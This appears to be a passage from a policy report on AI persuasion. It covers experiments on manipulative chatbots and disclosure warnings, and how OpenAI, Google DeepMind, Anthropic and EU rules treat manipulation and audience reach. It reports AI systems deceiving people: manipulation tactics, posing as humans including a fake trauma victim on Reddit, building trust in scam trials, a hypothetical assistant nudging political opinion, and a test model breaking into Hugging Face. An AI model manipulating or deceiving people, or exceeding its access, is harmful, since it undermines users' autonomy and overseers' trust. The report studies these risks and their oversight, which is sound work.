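In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it had none. Another language model did the counting. This difference in tactics did not produce a matching difference in influence:

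- On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but there was no clear difference between them.
- On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a preference people already had. It was no better at reversing one, or at getting people to invest part of their bonus.
- On health, it reversed more preferences than either the other version or the cards.

Appeals to guilt or fear may even have backfired, since people changed their minds less in conversations where Gemini used them. People changed their minds more in conversations where it disparaged others. However, these are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The experiments also counted every change of mind, including those that an honest argument in the same conversation may have caused.

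Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure. Most experiments on AI persuasion have recruited British or American adults, so their estimates may not hold elsewhere.

### Posing as a person

Hiding that the persuader is an AI seems to make it little more persuasive. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was no more persuasive when it posed as Nicole, the schoolteacher, than when it told people it was an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues that also found similar effects whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Posing as a person could even make a chatbot less persuasive, since people in Tomaino's experiments argued back less when they believed they were talking to an AI.

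An experiment on Reddit seems to point the other way. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Someone who finds a comment convincing can award it a "delta". According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, comments based only on the original post earned a delta 17% of the time. Comments that also drew on the poster's likely age, politics and other traits earned one 18% of the time. Comments from a model trained on successful past replies earned one 9% of the time, compared with 3% for ordinary users' comments.

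These figures can't show how much hiding the AI contributed, because the researchers never posted comparable comments with an AI label. Some accounts also had invented life stories, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of hiding the AI. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, notes that users objected especially to such claims of authority and personal trauma.

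The comparison with human users is also weak. They chose which posts to answer, and many probably wrote a quick reply, whereas the researchers had an AI judge pick each comment from 16 drafts. The researchers also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out those that later disappeared from the forum. If the three versions had equal shares of those 478, they earned about 70 deltas, or about 7% of all 1,061 posts even if none of the missing posts produced a delta. The missing posts alone therefore probably don't explain the AI's lead.

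A delta also shows only that someone who asked for counterarguments publicly acknowledged a change of view. It doesn't measure how much their view changed or whether the change lasted. *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university told 404 Media the results would not be published, so a fuller analysis may never appear.

One advantage of the experiment over most others is that nobody paid the users to read the comments. But the users had not agreed to take part in research. The forum's moderators complained and, according to Retraction Watch, said the university had given the lead researcher a formal warning.

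### Warnings and disclosure

If hiding an AI's identity adds little, revealing it should not protect people much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in July 2026 with 1,500 British adults, who talked to a campaign's chatbot about policies on which persuasion had previously worked well. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 scale points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its aim. They moved by only 6.3 points. The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group recognised that they had talked to an AI.

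A dishonest persuader won't reveal its instructions, but someone else can still warn people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (September 2026) tested warnings, given before the conversation, that language models can have motives other than accuracy and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments on political questions, the warnings reduced the change in opinion by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no clear extra protection. The warnings did not reduce people's general trust in AI by a statistically significant amount.

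In absolute terms, however, the warnings reduced persuasion by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiments covered questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they don't show whether a warning helps people reject lies or just makes them more sceptical of everything, including good advice.

In *Just the Facts*, researchers warned 132 believers in conspiracy theories that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and the warning made no detectable difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. The group was too small to rule out a moderate loss of persuasion, though the researchers' analysis suggests a loss of more than half is unlikely. Perhaps a warning reduces the persuasiveness of strong evidence less than that of a one-sided political argument. If so, warnings would hinder misleading persuaders more than honest ones, but establishing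 that would take an experiment that compares the two directly.

Warnings may also do little against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Labels warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less. But the labels did not significantly reduce people's belief that they were right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

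A similar gap may explain why "Sponsored" labels did so little in the book-buying experiment. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people knew some books were sponsored but didn't recognise the chatbot's descriptions as a sales pitch. A useful warning may have to explain how the chatbot is trying to influence people, as well as what it is or who paid for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise the possibility that even a good warning could become less effective if people see it every day, but they did not test this.

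### Forged evidence and sustained fraud

Experiments have tested false statements, misleading use of true ones, hidden aims and invented identities, but mostly in text and within a single conversation. Chatbots in the conspiracy experiments only described the evidence they invented, and none of these studies tested a forged document, a cloned voice or a fake video, which might convince someone who would not take a chatbot's word. The conspiracy experiments also recruited people who were already unsure, so they don't show whether a lying chatbot could persuade a firm sceptic.

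*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) is the closest test of sustained fraud. It examines romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals build an online relationship with someone before taking their money. In a seven-day trial, people chatted with a partner without knowing whether it was an AI or a human. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operators. The trial tested trust-building, which is an important part of such a scam, but agreeing to a request in a study is very different from handing over one's savings.

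An ethical experiment cannot let a chatbot defraud people to measure how well the fraud works. The DeepMind researchers used only small stakes for this reason and explained the deception afterwards. Reports from real victims can show how a scam operates, but not how many other people received the same messages and weren't fooled.

Researchers could still study how to protect people from real fraud without deceiving anyone. A bank could randomly choose which customers receive a warning about AI-run romance scams and compare losses. If one customer in 1,000 falls for such a scam each year and the warning prevents a quarter of cases, the bank would need about 220,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

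## Which measure developers and regulators use

Several AI developers and regulators have written rules about when they would act before a manipulative model reaches anyone. Most of these rules base their limits on how strongly a model can influence the people it talks to. The number of people is usually a secondary factor, and some rules leave it out.

### OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded it from low to critical. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, when it published a new version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself.

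In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It did not say which of these tests persuasion fails. The last is a likely candidate, because opinions tend to change slowly and the effect of a single conversation mostly fades. But if a small shift in opinion decides an election, the result stands even after opinions drift back.

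OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations. The restrictions and investigations target customers who misuse the products. If ChatGPT's ordinary answers leaned one way politically, only the Model Spec would apply, because no customer would have broken a rule.

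In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change, calling the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the first version and noting that other companies' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

Persuasion partly returned in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and EU law. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four major risks, and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI describes three levels of capability for cyberattacks and weapons, and what a model at each level could do, but sets no levels for manipulation. It also estimates how likely and how severe the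 harm would be for the other three risks, but not for manipulation, where it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". It argues that monitoring after release often suits manipulation better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI is changing the Preparedness Framework again. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), discusses hacking and models that escape human control, but doesn't mention persuasion. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed the same three tracked risks.

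### Google DeepMind added a threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities in its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in the latest version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in particular high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The definition covers change "over the course of interactions with the model", so it can include influence that builds up over many conversations. It gives no figure for how much change is substantial.

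Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory. The 2026 version also introduced lower warning levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though none for manipulation. The company recommends only moderate security against theft of a manipulative model, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on the Substack newsletter frontierrisk, welcomes the lower levels but criticises the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

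Google DeepMind considers reach only after testing what a model can do. If the model is below every threshold, the company counts the risk as acceptable. If the model reaches a threshold, the company considers how widely it plans to release the model, reasoning that a small private release may be much less risky than a large public one. A huge audience can therefore raise the assessed risk of a strongly manipulative model, but not of a weakly persuasive one.

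Anthropic's equivalent of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set no threshold for persuasion in its October 2024 version. The company acknowledged the risk but considered persuasion too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

### Two kinds of EU rule

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or techniques that people can't consciously perceive. It applies only if the techniques noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

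Whether a system violates Article 5 therefore depends on technique and harm. A system with only a hundred users can violate it, and having a hundred million users is not in itself a violation.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to counting reach. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and companies can choose to sign it to show they comply with other parts of the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would bind about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this risk to include the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among powerful decision-makers. Persuasion that looks honest can count as well as deception, particularly when people can't tell that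 someone is influencing them.

The code describes some risks as growing with a model's reach, and lists the number of users among the possible sources of risk. Under the code, companies should also consider how fast people are adopting their models. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, as quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL, mentions reach too, but it also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of advanced models.

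When companies set limits, the code also requires them to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. They may add other measures. A company could write a limit that becomes stricter as its audience grows, but it doesn't have to.

OpenAI's approach seems to fall short of this code. For each of the four named risks, signatories must set at least one measurable level that the model has not yet reached and estimate the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does neither for manipulation. The document is a public summary, so the full version sent to EU officials could contain more. But OpenAI describes its work as exploratory, which makes that less likely.

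### An assistant that moves 100 million people by 1 point

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and over a year its ordinary answers raise their support for a tax by an average of 1 percentage point. The tax gains a net 1 million supporters. The assistant says nothing false, and nobody told it to favour the tax.

| Rule | What it mainly depends on | Would it cover this assistant? |
|---|---|---|
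| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability in three other areas | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, with monitoring for influence campaigns | Probably not, since nobody is running a campaign |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Ability to change beliefs substantially | No, because the effect on each person is too small |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Capability in other areas | No |
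| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative technique and significant harm | No, because it uses no such technique |
| EU code of practice | Capability, with reach as a further factor | Perhaps in the risk assessment, but it need not exceed any limit |

The answers change if the company secretly instructed the assistant to promote the tax. This would fit OpenAI's description of a coordinated campaign to manipulate public opinion, although the company would be enforcing its own rule against itself. It would also satisfy the first part of Article 5, but a regulator would still have to show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made and that significant harm was likely. Changing someone's view of a tax may not meet either requirement.

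The EU code offers a better chance of finding the instruction, because a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes the system prompt before releasing a model. Salvi and colleagues put their instructions to promote particular books in the system prompt. But the report comes from the model's developer, so it wouldn't reveal what another company later tells the same model to do.

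Article 5 becomes more relevant if the effect is concentrated in a vulnerable minority. Suppose the 1-point average came entirely from 1 million seriously ill people whom the assistant convinced to stop taking their medication, each of whom could suffer significant harm. If the assistant had exploited a disability to influence them, Article 5's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could apply. Google DeepMind might also count this as a high-stakes situation, though a test on ordinary participants would be unlikely to detect it.

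For financial risks that come from scale, the definition of an incident matters more than the dollar threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives as one example of severe harm a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses "arising from a single incident". An assistant that steered 100 million users towards slightly worse savings accounts could cost them $10 each over a year, which also adds up to $1 billion. Whether this counts as severe harm depends on whether all those separate conversations are treated as one incident.

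### What to test before release and what to monitor afterwards

Before releasing a model, a company can run experiments much like those academics run. It can measure the model's efficacy (how far it changes people's minds) and its propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics). Google DeepMind (2026) measured both in its manipulation experiments.

Once a model is in use, its provider can learn things that no experiment can tell it in advance.

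| Quantity | Tests before release | A provider's records of use |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per conversation | Measurable, usually with paid participants | Invisible without a survey and a comparison group |
| Attempts to manipulate | Measurable in staged conversations | Measurable in real ones |
| Reach | Only a forecast | Measurable |
| Repetition | Measurable for as long as the trial lasts | Measurable for as long as people use the product |
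| Strongly affected minorities | Usually too few participants to detect | Warning signs are countable, but their cause is unclear |

The EU code requires companies to show that their tests are a reasonable guide to what happens outside them. This is difficult for persuasion because of forced exposure: test participants have to engage with messages they might otherwise ignore. A company could try to meet the requirement by describing how its test differs from ordinary use, which is much easier than measuring how much the difference affects the results.

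OpenAI has a good argument for monitoring when the danger is a covert campaign. AI-generated social media posts gave away the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, and investigators traced them to a website of copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. Testing the model before release could not have found any of this. However, such investigations don't show how many people's minds a campaign changed.

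Monitoring of individual conversations could also miss the assistant in the example. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models during training and testing, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads being monitored. The detectors target behaviour such as data theft and unauthorised access, which a single session often reveals. The assistant's slight lean towards a tax may look reasonable in every conversation and become apparent only across thousands of them.

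A provider would need to run an experiment within its own product to find out whether the lean changes opinions. It could randomly keep some users on a version without the lean and later survey both groups about the tax. With opinion evenly divided, it would need answers from about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. The two groups together would make up less than 0.1% of the assistant's users. If the provider used the previous version for comparison and that version leaned the same way, the experiment would not detect the effect.

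Such a survey would also require the company to collect its users' political opinions, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. People who worry about a company's influence over politics may not want it to keep those records.

Outside researchers can't easily do this work instead. The EU code requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards, so that evaluators can test capability and propensity themselves. The code also encourages companies to support outside research on their models' effects, but it doesn't entitle evaluators to usage records. Regulators therefore depend largely on what companies choose to measure and report about reach, repetition and affected minorities.

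### Whether reach belongs to the model

Developers can object that reach depends on how a model is deployed, not on the model itself. The same model might run an assistant with 100 million users and a tool that a dozen accountants use. Nobody knows before release which products will become popular, whereas a capability test gives a result in time to act on it. A limit based on audience size could also penalise a harmless assistant for being popular. The EU code partly reflects this view, since it regulates models and leaves the products built on them to other rules.

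The objection is weak for companies that control both the model and the product. OpenAI makes its models and runs ChatGPT, and Google does the same with Gemini. They decide who gets a new model, whether it becomes the default, what it remembers and what its system prompt contains, and they can count its users. Google DeepMind considers a narrower release less risky, and the EU code recommends expanding access gradually as evidence comes in, so both sets of rules already treat reach as something a company can adjust.

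The case for measuring effect per conversation before release is much stronger for models that anyone can download. After publishing such a model, the developer can't count its users, read its conversations or withdraw it, so tests before release are the developer's main opportunity to prevent harm. When another business builds an assistant on a model it rents, that business may be the only one that knows who uses the assistant and how often they return. A rule about reach would have to apply to that business as well as to the developer.

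Even where one company controls everything, a limit that fully accounted for reach would be hard to enforce. Suppose a regulator wanted to investigate any assistant that might have changed the minds of a net 100,000 people. For an assistant with 1 million users, that is an effect of 10 percentage points, which an experiment with about 400 people in each group would probably detect. For an assistant with 100 million users, it is only 0.1 points, which would take millions of people in each group to detect.
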